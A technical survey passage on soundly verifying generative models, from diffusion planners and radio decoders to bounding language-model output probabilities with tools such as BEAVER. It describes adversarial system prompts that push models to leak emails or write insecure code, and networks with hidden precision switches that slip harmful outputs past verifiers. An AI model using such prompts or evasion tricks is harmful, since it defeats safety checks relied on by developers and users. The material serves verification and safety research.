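Once the boxes existed, the certified generator took about half a second to produce 200 valid trajectories, compared with 20 minutes for the gradient search. But each check with CROWN took about two minutes. Widening one box from 0.01 to 0.1 takes 19 checks, or 38 minutes, although several boxes can grow in parallel. The boxes must also be rebuilt for each new starting position of the vehicle. The formula covers only the planned positions at each time step, not the path between them.

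The guarantee reduces the variety of the generator's output. The latent vectors for the maze have roughly 24 coordinates, about one for each of the trajectory's 24 time steps. In 24 dimensions, a box that extends 0.1 to each side contains a random z with a probability of at most 4 × 10⁻²⁷, and even one that extends 1 to each side reaches only about 10⁻⁴. Twenty small boxes make a useful new generator, but their total probability is too small to give a useful lower bound for the original one.

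Diffusion models were much harder to verify. To get any results, Giacomarra and colleagues shortened the trajectories to 17 time steps in the maze and 16 at the crossroads, used six denoising steps, allowed random numbers only at the start, and weakened the formulas. These models had about 30 outputs and as many latent variables. Each check still took about two hours, so widening a box to 0.1 would take 38 hours. Separate boxes were difficult to find because the gradient search kept returning to the same regions. They could not verify the drone task, which has a third coordinate and needed more denoising steps.

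### Decoders that receive radio signals

In a learned communication system, one network compresses an image into a short list of numbers (its code), a radio transmits the code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the noisy code it receives. The latent variable is this noisy code. Because the original image is known, a proof only has to cover a small region around its code, not the whole latent distribution.

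In *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, Le, Duong and colleagues (February 2026) verify the encoder, the decoder and a classifier as one network. Their framework, VSCAN, allows for blur in the original image, noise in the channel, and noise that an attacker adds using a small generator. A mixed-integer solver first computes bounds on the output of the attacker's generator. A standard verifier then checks whether any combination of the three disturbances can change the classifier's label. VSCAN proved in 263 of 600 cases that none could. In some of these cases, the rebuilt images were heavily distorted although the classifier still labelled them correctly, so a proof does not show that the image was rebuilt well.

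With the verifier NeuralSAT, the number of proofs fell sharply as the code grew longer:

| Latent numbers | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 150 | 105 | 45 |
| 32 | 13 | 95 | 192 |
| 64 | 1 | 94 | 205 |

Le and colleagues conclude that short codes are more secure, but the table supports only the weaker claim that they are easier to verify. With longer codes, the verifier proved fewer cases safe, but it also found slightly fewer counterexamples. It left more cases undecided, and these may or may not be safe.

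In October, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) followed with bounds on the rebuilt image itself. Their paper, *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, verifies decoders for colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. They place a box around the transmitted code, extending three standard deviations of the channel noise to each side, and bound the average pixel error for every code in the box. The box shrinks as the signal-to-noise ratio rises, from 0.67 on each side of every latent number at 10 decibels to 0.067 at 30 decibels.

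| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7,700 | 29,100 | 143,400 |
| Latent numbers | 64 | 384 | 512 |
| Error bound at 30 decibels, ordinary training | 0.10 | 0.19 | above 1 |
| Error bound at 30 decibels, training for low sensitivity | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Probability that all the noise stays in the box | 84% | 35% | 25% |

A bound above 1 is useless because pixel values range from 0 to 1. The second kind of training penalises the decoder for reacting strongly to small changes in the code. It made the large decoder verifiable but made the rebuilt images about 2 decibels worse.

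The last row of the table follows from the three-standard-deviation limit, which has the same weakness as the cutoff for Bayesian networks in the fifth section. For the random channel, the proof for the large decoder guarantees only a 0.25 probability that the error bound holds. The real probability is probably much higher, since noise slightly outside the box rarely ruins an image. To guarantee 99%, the box would have to extend about 4.3 standard deviations to each side, which would increase the error bound.

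Le and colleagues also sent ten images over a real radio link, 30 times each. The worst error was 0.082, below the largest proved bound of 0.128. This is a useful check that the noise model fits the equipment.

### General tools and the yearly competition

Each of the generator studies adapted a verifier to its own models. A general tool would save that work. NNV3, a toolbox that Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) presented in September, probably supports the widest range of network types. It describes a set of images as a star set, which is a central image plus a weighted sum of variation images. Linear inequalities limit the weights.

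NNV3 accepts transposed convolutions, which many decoders use to enlarge an image, and neural differential equations, which have the same mathematical form as a continuous flow model. But none of the tests that Tumlin and colleagues report involves a generator, and they list autoencoders and transformers as ongoing work. NNV3 can also analyse classifiers for video and medical scans, networks on graphs, and networks with slightly uncertain weights. For a classifier of four-frame video clips, it proved robustness in seven of ten cases. For networks too large for sound analysis, it offers a statistical mode, which used 9,230 random samples for each property of an object detector.

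The competition for network verifiers includes a generator benchmark called cgan, short for conditional GAN. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers of nnenum entered their tool for this benchmark, and the teams behind α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, which finished first and third overall, entered every benchmark. A tool earns ten points for proving a property or finding a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. VNN-LIB queries give the inputs no distribution, so a correct answer only settles whether every latent vector in a region satisfies the property. Anyone who wants a probability has to add up the probabilities of such regions afterwards.

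### Too many latent variables

The reach of verification depends more on how much uncertainty enters the network and how strongly the network amplifies it than on the number of parameters. In their paper on VSCAN, Le and colleagues note that tools in the competition have verified networks with 120 million parameters, while VSCAN failed on a system with 160,000 parameters when that system had 64 latent numbers.

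If a box extends a distance r to each side in d dimensions, its corners lie r·√d from the centre, so a decoder that can stretch distances by a factor K may move the output by up to K·r·√d. For the large image decoder, the penalty in low-sensitivity training reduced the known limit on K from 215.6 to 25.5. This is why a decoder with 512 latent dimensions could have a tighter bound than an ordinary one with 384.

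Such training cannot solve the problem for a generator that has to work for every z, because the boxes must cover most of the normal distribution. Splitting each coordinate of the face decoder's latent variable once would create 2³² (about four billion) boxes. ApproxLine avoids this by examining only a line, and Certified Guidance does so by keeping only the boxes it can verify.

Sometimes many uncertain numbers have a common cause. For example, a receiver that misjudges the phase of a radio wave rotates all the transmitted symbols by the same angle. When Le and colleagues gave every latent number its own interval for this error, they certified 19 of 350 cases for the large decoder. When they described the rotation with two numbers and added a layer that applied it to every symbol, they certified 192.

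### Thousands of outputs

A 64 × 64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers. A verifier that bounds each number separately loses information in the same way as PROLIP in the fifth section. The resulting box contains many images that the generator cannot make, and a classifier may well fail on some of them.

CROWN reduces this loss by working backwards from the property. It helps if the property depends on a single number, such as the average error, even if that number combines thousands of pixels. The absolute error |r| of a pixel value equals ReLU(r) + ReLU(−r), so Le and colleagues could append the error calculation to the decoder as two more neurons per pixel value, or 6,144 neurons for a picture of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours.

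Star sets keep the relationships between pixels, but each variation image is as large as the output. Tumlin and colleagues report that larger frames and longer videos require more of these images, which increases memory use and running time.

### Attention and normalisation layers

The decoders in these studies consist mostly of convolutions and simple activation functions. Many modern image generators also use attention layers, which replace each part of an image with a weighted average of all the parts. The network computes the weights from the image, so both the weights and the values they multiply are uncertain.

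Suppose two parts each have the value 1 and a weight between 0.3 and 0.7. The weights always add up to 1, so their weighted average is exactly 1. A verifier that treats the weights as independent gets a range from 0.6 to 1.4. With hundreds of parts and dozens of layers, such errors can make the bounds useless.

Normalisation layers can cause a similar problem. Batch normalisation uses fixed constants after training, so a verifier can treat it as a linear layer. Layer and group normalisation divide by the standard deviation of the current values. If a value lies between 1 and 3 and the standard deviation between 0.1 and 2, interval arithmetic can only bound the quotient between 0.5 and 30.

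Some verifiers can handle attention. PyRAT and the library behind α,β-CROWN support transformers, but NNV3 does not yet. Le and colleagues leave transformer-based image decoders as an open problem because their bounds cover only simpler activation functions.

When a verifier can't handle a layer, one option is to change the network. Le and colleagues' verifier had no rule for transposed convolutions, so they replaced each one with two simpler layers and retrained the decoder, which lowered image quality by at most 0.35 decibels. They rejected a similar replacement for the activation function because it would have lowered quality by about 2 decibels, and derived new bounds instead. A replacement is legitimate if people then use the new network, but the proof doesn't apply to the old one.

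### Errors that grow from step to step

A diffusion model subtracts an estimate of the noise from the current image and repeats this many times. Both terms depend on the same image, so interval arithmetic fails for the same reason it did for s − s in the second section.

Suppose a sampler generates a single number x, and its network always estimates the noise as x/2. Each step subtracts this estimate, which halves x. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.016 and 0.016 after six steps. Interval arithmetic subtracts [−0.5, 0.5] from [−1, 1] and gets [−1.5, 1.5], so the interval grows by half at each step. It extends to about 11 on each side of zero after six steps, and to more than 600 million after 50.

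Linear bounds are exact in this example because its network is linear. In a real network, each neuron that could be on or off adds a small error, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. Consistent with this, Giacomarra and colleagues found interval bounds useless but could handle six steps with CROWN. Using fewer steps shortens the proof, but the model may then generate poor trajectories.

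### Fresh noise at every step

A sampler that adds noise at every step uses up to 210 random numbers to produce 30 output numbers in six denoising steps. Giacomarra and colleagues reduced this to 30 by switching to a deterministic version, which uses the same trained network but draws noise only at the start. They note that its outputs vary much less. The deterministic version is therefore a different program, and a proof about it does not apply to the noisy sampler.

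For an image of 64 × 64 pixels and 50 noisy steps, the number of random inputs is about 627,000. A box that contains all of them in 99% of runs must extend about 5.7 standard deviations to each side. The verifier must then allow for the worst case in that box, where every draw pushes the image in the same direction. Real noise mostly cancels out, so the sum of 50 standard normal draws stays within 18 of zero in 99% of runs, but the box allows it to reach 285.

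A supermartingale would account for the cancelling because it tracks averages instead of worst cases. But it would have to be a function of all 12,288 numbers in the image, and checking it would have to include the denoising network. Nothing in the third section was nearly that large.

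## Can a language model's output distribution be bounded soundly?

Sound bounds on a language model's output distribution are possible for short responses, even though some models have tens of billions of parameters and, like a noisy diffusion sampler, a language model makes a random draw at every step. The model draws each token from a finite list, and it computes the probability of every token on the list before it draws. A tool can therefore run the network and add up probabilities without analysing the network's internals.

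### Adding up responses

For a fixed prompt, the possible responses form a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its path:

μ(t₁ … tₙ) = P(t₁ | prompt) · P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) · … · P(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

To get the probabilities of all branches at one point, the tool runs the network once (a forward pass) on the prompt and the tokens so far. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) defines the same structure, called a "sampling tree", and also models the judge who interprets the output.

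Suppose the first token is A, B or C, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

- After A, the response always ends, and it satisfies the property. This settles a probability of 0.7.
- After B, the response ends in a violation with probability 0.9. This settles 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and leaves 0.02 undecided.
- The tool has not yet looked at what follows C, so 0.1 is undecided.

The probability that a response satisfies the property is at least 0.70 and at most 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. The difference of 0.12 is the undecided mass. Computing these bounds took three forward passes, one for the prompt alone, one after A and one after B. A larger network would make each pass slower, but the calculation would be the same. DPNL, from the fifth section, bounds its probabilities the same way, using partly assigned digits instead of partly written text.

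*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) tests LLMCHECKER, an early tool of this kind, on models such as Llama, Gemma and Mistral. At each step, LLMCHECKER follows the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, such as 0.9, or until it reaches a maximum number of tokens. It sends all other tokens to a single end state. Gemma needed only three tokens on average to reach 0.9. If every step keeps 90% of the probability, though, ten steps keep only 35%. LLMCHECKER's results are exact for the reduced process it builds, but a sound bound for the full model has to count the other 65% as undecided.

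### Searching the likeliest responses first

The verifier in *BEAVER* keeps a list of all undecided sequences, finished or not, and always takes the one with the highest probability, instead of using a fixed share per step. If the sequence is unfinished, BEAVER makes one forward pass and adds all its continuations to the list. If it is finished, an oracle decides whether it has the property. BEAVER stops when no undecided sequence has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε, or when it has used up its budget of forward passes. The bounds are sound whenever it stops.

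In one example, a model must write a command that lists all files, and a response violates the property if it contains `rm`, `chmod` or `/etc/passwd`. The first word is `ls` with probability 0.60, `echo` with 0.15 and `rm` with 0.12, and rarer options share the rest. With a tolerance of 0.08, BEAVER finds three harmless commands with a total probability of 0.58 and one violation, `rm -rf /home`, with probability 0.09. After eight forward passes, the bounds on the probability of satisfying the property are [0.58, 0.91].

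Three of these passes only completed the command that starts with `rm`, which was already certain to violate the property. For properties like this one, BEAVER can also call the oracle on unfinished responses. It would then count `rm` and `chmod` as violations immediately, which lowers the upper bound to 0.83 and saves the three passes. This is sound only if no continuation can undo a violation.

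BEAVER proves that its search order reaches a given tolerance in the fewest forward passes possible for a verifier that starts from nothing and extends one sequence per pass. Adding a token never makes a sequence more probable, so if a sequence has a probability above ε, so do all its prefixes. Every verifier of this kind has to extend all unfinished sequences with probability above ε, and BEAVER extends only those.

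Despite this theorem, BEAVER can miss the tightest bounds possible from a given number of passes. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4. After X there are thousands of possible continuations, and after Y the response always ends. A pass on Y would settle 0.4 of the probability, but BEAVER takes X first and settles almost nothing. A verifier with a good heuristic for choosing branches could do better. The developers tried a rule that prioritizes parts of the tree where the search has already found violations. On one set of 300 prompts, it left 122 undecided, compared with BEAVER's 143, but it used 30% more passes.

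The tolerance also doesn't limit the width of the interval. With ε = 0.001, the search can end with 250 undecided sequences of probability 0.001 each, which leaves the bounds 0.25 apart.

A modern language model's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, too many to store after every forward pass. BEAVER keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping when they cover 99% of the probability or when it has kept 500. It adds the probability of the discarded tokens to the upper bound, so the bounds remain sound for the full model.

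### What BEAVER certified

The revised version of the paper tests five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts for each. Every prompt combines a request with a system prompt that pressures the model to misbehave.

- In the privacy task, a violation is a response of up to 16 tokens that contains one of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails.
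- In the secure-code task, the model continues a C or C++ file by up to 32 tokens, and a violation is a match with a rule for insecure code.
- In the toxicity task, the model completes a sentence in up to 32 tokens. A violation is a score of at least 0.5 from Detoxify, a trained classifier, at any point in the response.

BEAVER certifies a prompt as risky if its upper bound on the probability of a good response is below 0.9, and as safe if its lower bound is at least 0.9. A "safe" prompt may therefore still produce a violation in one response out of ten. The table shows the number of prompts with each verdict:

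| Model | Secure code: risky | Safe | Undecided | Toxicity: risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

A model's rank depends on the task. Qwen3-4B has the fewest risky toxicity prompts by far, but about as many risky secure-code prompts as Gemma. On the privacy task, each of the five models has between 145 and 162 risky prompts.

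BEAVER took about two minutes on average for a secure-code or toxicity prompt. It can process 32 prompts at once, so a set of 300 took less than 25 minutes on one graphics processor, or on two for the 70-billion-parameter model. On toxicity, that model needed 511 passes per prompt, compared with 560 for the smallest model. A network of this size would be far too large for the verifiers in the fourth section.

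The developers compared BEAVER with a sampling verifier that draws complete responses at random. This verifier also gives sound bounds, because it computes the exact probability of each response it draws and counts every distinct response only once. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky and used less than a quarter of the forward passes. The sampling verifier has to generate a full response each time, and repeated responses do not tighten its bounds. On secure code, BEAVER certified only 1.2 times as many prompts as risky. On privacy, the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, although the sampling verifier needed 13 times as many passes.

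This comparison doesn't include ordinary sampling with a statistical guarantee, which could probably decide many of the toxicity prompts with about as many forward passes. For Gemma, BEAVER used an average of 595 passes per prompt, enough to draw 18 responses of 32 tokens. If five of the 18 were non-toxic, which would be typical for this model, the 99% Clopper–Pearson interval would have an upper limit of 0.61, far below 0.9. However, BEAVER's bounds hold with certainty, and its search also returns the violating responses with their probabilities.

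### Why so many prompts stay undecided

BEAVER left between 40% and 54% of the secure-code prompts undecided. It could settle more of them with a lower tolerance, as these results for Qwen3-4B show:

| Tolerance | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Average width of the bounds | Passes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 24 | 176 | 0.39 | 219 |
| 0.001 | 104 | 53 | 143 | 0.25 | 1,161 |
| 0.0001 | 108 | 93 | 99 | 0.15 | 6,126 |

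Each further step takes five or six times as many passes. With 28 times as many passes as in the first row, a third of the prompts are still undecided.

Most of the newly settled prompts were safe. Risk is easier to certify than safety because BEAVER only has to find violations with a total probability above 0.1. To certify safety, it has to find good responses with a total probability of at least 0.9, and a model can usually phrase a good response in many ways. In the developers' test with a reasoning model, BEAVER examined 301 cases in which the model had decided to refuse a toxic request. It could certify only one as safe, because the refusals had so many different wordings that most fell below the tolerance.

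### Searching only for harm

A method published by Nazeri and colleagues in July 2026 computes only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response, so it cannot prove safety. They assume that a response stays harmful once it has become harmful, so the full probability of each harmful prefix the search finds can be added to the bound. The bound is sound even if the search covers only part of the tree of possible responses. The search can therefore use a heuristic without guarantees, which estimates from the network's internal activations which branches are likely to become harmful.

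Such a search can find harmful responses that sampling misses. For one dangerous request to a Llama model with three billion parameters, plain sampling found no harmful response, while the search proved that the probability of one was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. It also returned the harmful responses, which developers could use to retrain the model. But a positive bound alone means little, because almost every response has a nonzero probability at ordinary temperatures.

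The bounds can also be far too low. In two experiments with an eight-billion-parameter model at temperature 1, between 2.5% and 10% of ordinary samples were harmful, but the proved bounds were all below 10⁻⁸. With responses of up to 128 tokens and a budget of about 1,000 tokens, the search found only a few of the huge number of harmful responses, each with a minute probability. For the same experiments, the Clopper–Pearson lower limits at 95% confidence were at least 0.0006.

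BEAVER reimplements this method and runs it with the same budget on 50 prompts per task. For secure code, the reimplemented method certified 12 prompts as risky with one model and 13 with another, while BEAVER certified 19 and 18. For toxicity, it certified 6 and 20, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47. The reimplemented method can't certify any prompt as safe. The comparison favours BEAVER because a prompt counted as risky when its violations had a total probability above 0.1, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer violations.

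For rare harms, an estimate may be more useful than a very low sound bound. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights them by their probability under the original. Harmful responses are more common in these samples, so estimating their probability takes fewer samples, but the estimate is not guaranteed to be correct.

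### Markov chains for a planning model

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) turns the tree into a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Each state is the text so far. The standard model checker PRISM then computes the probability of reaching a state with a given label. A user can ask further questions about the chain without running the network again, such as how likely the model is to reach a step where its two most likely tokens are almost tied.

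To keep the chain small, the tool follows only tokens with a probability of at least 0.5%. It sends the remaining mass to an end state called LOW_PROB, along with any path whose total probability has dropped below 0.0001. Paths that reach 20 tokens without ending go to a state called TRUNCATED. If D is the probability that the chain ends in a finished output with the property, the true probability lies between

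D and D + P(LOW_PROB) + P(TRUNCATED).

The two added terms are the undecided mass.

A refinement loop then narrows the interval. Each round restores the five most probable discarded branches, extends the tree below them and runs PRISM again. This resembles BEAVER's search order, except that the loop starts from a tree the tool has already built with fixed thresholds.

The main test is a small GPT-2 model with four layers and 53 tokens that plans how to manufacture a part. The property is that the plan starts with one shaping operation, such as casting, and that any finishing operations come last. There are only 7,840 possible part descriptions, and Spieker and colleagues checked every one in the test sets. They compared versions of the model trained on different shares of the data:

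| Training data | Test accuracy | Mean probability of finished plans in the chain | Inputs certified at 0.9 or more | Median LOW_PROB mass before refinement | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 0.128 | 0% | 0.929 | 0.919 |
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.845 | 25.2% | 0.163 | 0.120 |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 | 57.6% | 0.090 | 0.067 |
| 30% | 100% | 0.949 | 97.1% | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 | 100% | 0.027 | 0.021 |

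Spieker and colleagues conclude that test accuracy conceals failures, since four of the five versions look nearly perfect by that measure. But the table doesn't show that the version trained on 15% of the data makes badly ordered plans. Its certified share is low because some of the probability is undecided, and all of that probability could belong to well-ordered plans. The tool found no badly ordered plan for any input in the versions trained on 10% or more of the data. The version trained on 1% has a proven fault. In the worst case, its most likely badly ordered plan begins with grinding, a finishing operation, and has a probability of 0.0035.

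Five rounds of refinement removed about a quarter of the undecided mass for the better-trained versions. They removed only 1% of it for the worst version, where refinement would be most useful, because that version spreads its probability over too many plans.

In a second test, a GPT-2 model with 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens wrote molecules as strings of characters, and chemistry software checked whether each one could exist. The average chain had 13,150 states, compared with 16 for a well-trained planning model, and took eight minutes per prompt to build. The tool found valid molecules for 90 of the 200 prompts. For these 90, the average total probability was 0.084 for valid molecules and 0.248 for all finished strings. Spieker and colleagues infer that about two thirds of the finished probability mass is invalid. This holds for the finished strings in the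 chain, but most of the mass belongs to strings the chain left unfinished, which could have a different share of valid molecules. The model may also be able to produce valid molecules for the other 110 prompts, even though the tool found none.

### The effect of response length

Suppose a model's most likely token has probability 0.9 at every step. The most likely 100-token response then has probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would stop following even this response after 66 tokens. If the only alternative token at each step has probability 0.1, BEAVER would make about 3,100 forward passes before stopping. Unless it found an early violation, its bounds would still be the initial [0, 1].

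A lower tolerance is no solution, because the number of responses grows too quickly. This table shows how many responses a verifier has to find to cover 90% of the probability in this example, if it always picks the likeliest ones:

| Response length | Probability of the likeliest response | Responses needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 0.19 | about 570 |
| 32 tokens | 0.03 | about 230,000 |
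| 100 tokens | 0.00003 | about 3 × 10¹⁶ |

Real models are less regular than this. They assign many tokens a probability close to 1, and the number of responses to enumerate multiplies only at the less certain steps. If the most likely token had probability 0.999 at every step, the most likely 100-token response would have probability 0.90, and enumerating that one response would be enough. Enumeration can therefore work for long outputs that allow little variation, but a chat model's answer can usually be worded in many ways.

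Early violations are an exception, because once a response contains a violation, every continuation of it does too. If a model starts with an insult in 20% of responses, BEAVER can certify the prompt as risky however long the responses are. Nothing similar helps to prove safety, because a response that starts harmlessly can still become harmful.

The published tests avoid the problem by capping responses at a short length. BEAVER's limits of 16 and 32 tokens suit email addresses and single lines of code, but 32 tokens are only one or two sentences of English. BEAVER also treats a response that reaches the cap as finished. A safe verdict on toxicity therefore covers only the first 32 tokens, and a model whose output becomes abusive in the third sentence could pass. Spieker and colleagues count responses that reach the cap as undecided, which gives wider bounds but doesn't assume that the rest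 is harmless.

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before a short answer, so BEAVER samples the chain and enumerates only the answers that can follow it. The bounds are certain for each sampled chain, but any conclusion about the model's chains in general is statistical. One experiment tested whether a harmless chain leads to a harmless answer, using 50 chains for each of ten prompts. When the code drafted in the chain passed the security rules, BEAVER still certified the answer as risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another. In the cases inspected, the draft stopped just before the insecure line and the answer added it, so the risk was not visible in the chain even though the answer was consistent with the draft.

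### Temperature, access and the oracle

A bound applies only to the sampling settings used to compute it. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, they have 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5. Lower temperatures concentrate the probability on fewer responses, which makes enumeration easier. BEAVER's main results are for temperature 1 with no restriction on the choice of tokens, but it also tests Qwen3-4B with other settings. At temperature 0.7, with the choice limited to the 20 most likely tokens and to the top 80% of the probability, the number of undecided secure-code prompts fell from 144 to 9, the number of safe ones rose from 53 to 189, and the number of risky ones hardly changed. A company that runs a model with fixed settings can therefore get much tighter bounds for its own service. Those bounds will not apply if someone downloads the weights and chooses different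 settings.

Spieker and colleagues also varied the temperature. For the planning models trained on 30% and 70% of the data, the certified share of inputs stayed at 97% or more up to temperature 1 and fell sharply at 1.3. Higher temperatures move more probability to tokens below the 0.5% threshold, so the certified share may have fallen without the plans getting worse.

All these methods need the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. Developers can get these probabilities for their own models, and anyone can get them for open-weight models, but the BEAVER paper rules out models available only through an API. For those models, a user can still sample responses and compute a statistical bound.

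Every bound also depends on the oracle, which raises the same problem as the substitute properties for images. Nazeri and colleagues mostly used lists of forbidden words, so a refusal that mentions one of these words would count as harmful. With a trained classifier, the result depends on its threshold. In an earlier test of 318 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, BEAVER certified 243 as risky when a Detoxify score of 0.4 counted as toxic and 201 when the threshold was 0.8. Each count is correct for the definition of toxicity it uses. For secure code, BEAVER also checks unfinished responses, which relies on the unproved assumption that later code can't undo a match with one of the rules.

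### From one prompt to many

A user could list every input to the planning model but not every prompt for a chatbot, so BEAVER's developers sample prompts from a distribution. They then compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of prompts that BEAVER certifies as risky.

The prompt distributions combine 32 to 50 requests per task with system prompts that a program builds from templates. One template presents the model as a tool for repairing damaged databases. The program also inserts random instructions, such as an order not to refuse. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the privacy prompts are risky for each of the five models. For secure code, the figure is at least 27% for every model and 46% for Llama-3.3-70B. For toxicity, the lower bounds range from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma. These percentages describe attacks of this kind, and ordinary users would presumably see far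 fewer violations.

BEAVER counts undecided prompts as not risky, so the lower end of each interval is also a valid lower limit on the true share of risky prompts, but the upper end is not a valid upper limit. For Qwen2.5-14B on secure code, the interval runs from 34% to 46%, but BEAVER left 161 of the 300 prompts undecided, so the true number of risky prompts in that sample could be anywhere from 120 to 281.

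An interval for randomly drawn prompts is little help against an attacker who searches for a risky one. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for models with a narrow job, such as customer support. Its method, VALID, gives upper bounds on the probability of off-topic answers, and these bounds are meant to hold for adversarial prompts too. The guarantee doesn't cover whether an on-topic answer is wrong or harmful.

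## Can a tool give a wrong answer although its theorem is correct?

A tool can give a wrong answer even if its soundness theorem is correct. The theorem describes an algorithm that calculates with real numbers, but the program that runs the algorithm stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation. The program may also contain bugs, as GuBPI once did.

### How rounding produces a false proof

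Suppose a computer rounds every result to the nearest number with three significant decimal digits. A verifier needs an upper limit on a sum of four terms, which are at most 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The exact limit is 101.2. But the computer adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same for the other two terms, so its limit is 100. If the verifier is checking that the sum never exceeds 101, it reports a proof of a false claim.

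Outward rounding prevents this by always rounding upper limits up and lower limits down. Here the computer gets 101, then 102, then 103. The limit of 103 is sound but looser, so the verifier can no longer prove the true claim that the sum stays below 102.

Real computers keep about 7 decimal digits in single precision and about 16 in double precision, so each error is much smaller. But a neuron may add thousands of terms, and the errors can accumulate from layer to layer. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents an efficient way to find cases in which these errors make two verifiers unsound.

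Small errors usually have little effect on a probability. In the running example, an error of 10⁻⁶ in x moves the border at z = 1.5 by 5 × 10⁻⁷ and changes P(x ≤ 2) by less than 10⁻⁷. Small errors can have a much larger effect on P(x ≤ 0), because x is exactly 0 with probability 0.69. If rounding made the tool's lower limit on x slightly positive where x is 0, the tool would report an upper bound of 0 on P(x ≤ 0), although the true value is 0.69.

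### The network that people actually run

Outward rounding keeps a verifier's bounds valid for the network as a mathematical function, but the deployed network's outputs can differ slightly because the computer running it also rounds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds enclose the output of the mathematical function, and practically sound if they enclose the output of the deployed network. They prove that a theoretically sound verifier need not be practically sound.

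A verifier can give a wrong answer if the deployed network adds the same numbers in a different order, because rounding can change the result. In double precision with rounding down, computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 has one binary digit too many and is rounded to 2⁵³. In the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the result is 1. A verifier that uses the second order gets the interval [1, 1], even with outward rounding, because every step is exact. A deployed network that uses the first order returns 0, which lies outside the interval.

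An attacker can exploit such differences. The value s = 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. Let g be a harmless output and b a harmful one, both between 0 and some large number M. The network

ReLU(g − M·(1 − s)) + ReLU(b − M·s)

then returns g if s = 1 and b if s = 0. A proof about the mathematical function covers only g, but a user who runs the network in single precision gets b. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden switches that react to the precision or the order of operations, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed outputs correctly. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, since it would still analyse the mathematical function.

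This attack requires someone who can design the network and knows where it will run. The differences are usually much smaller in honestly trained networks, but they can still change a result near the border between two classes.

### The tests behind JET

In July 2026, Tsao and Talbot's *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* tested four established verifiers and their own solver, JET, on nine problems from SAT-ReLU. This benchmark turns logical formulas into networks, much like the three-coin example in the fourth section. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so the right answers are known. Many verifiers first run an "attack", a quick search for a counterexample. Tsao and Talbot switched the attacks off to test the proof methods alone and allowed five minutes per problem.

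| Tool | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| PyRAT, CPU with outward rounding | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT, CPU or GPU | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Marabou, CPU | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, CPU or GPU | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Two tools gave the five wrong answers, all on the same two small problems, and each answer was a false proof of safety. Tsao and Talbot blame rounding but do not trace any of the errors to a particular operation. α,β-CROWN had made no mistakes on this benchmark with its competition settings, which include attacks and a different solver.

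SAT-ReLU is also unusually sensitive to rounding. In a valid counterexample every input must be exactly 0 or 1, and the network has a second output that becomes positive for any other input. The counterexamples are therefore isolated points on the border of the property, where a tiny error can exclude them. If the inputs had a continuous distribution, such points would have probability 0, so missing them would not change a probability bound.

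JET combines interval arithmetic and outward rounding with a search that also works backwards from the property. In the running example, suppose z lies between 0 and 2 and the solver searches for an output above 2. The second neuron is off, so the first must return more than 2. This requires z > 1.5, so the solver can discard three quarters of the range without splitting it. JET then halves the remaining boxes and tests their midpoints, stopping at a width of 10⁻⁶.

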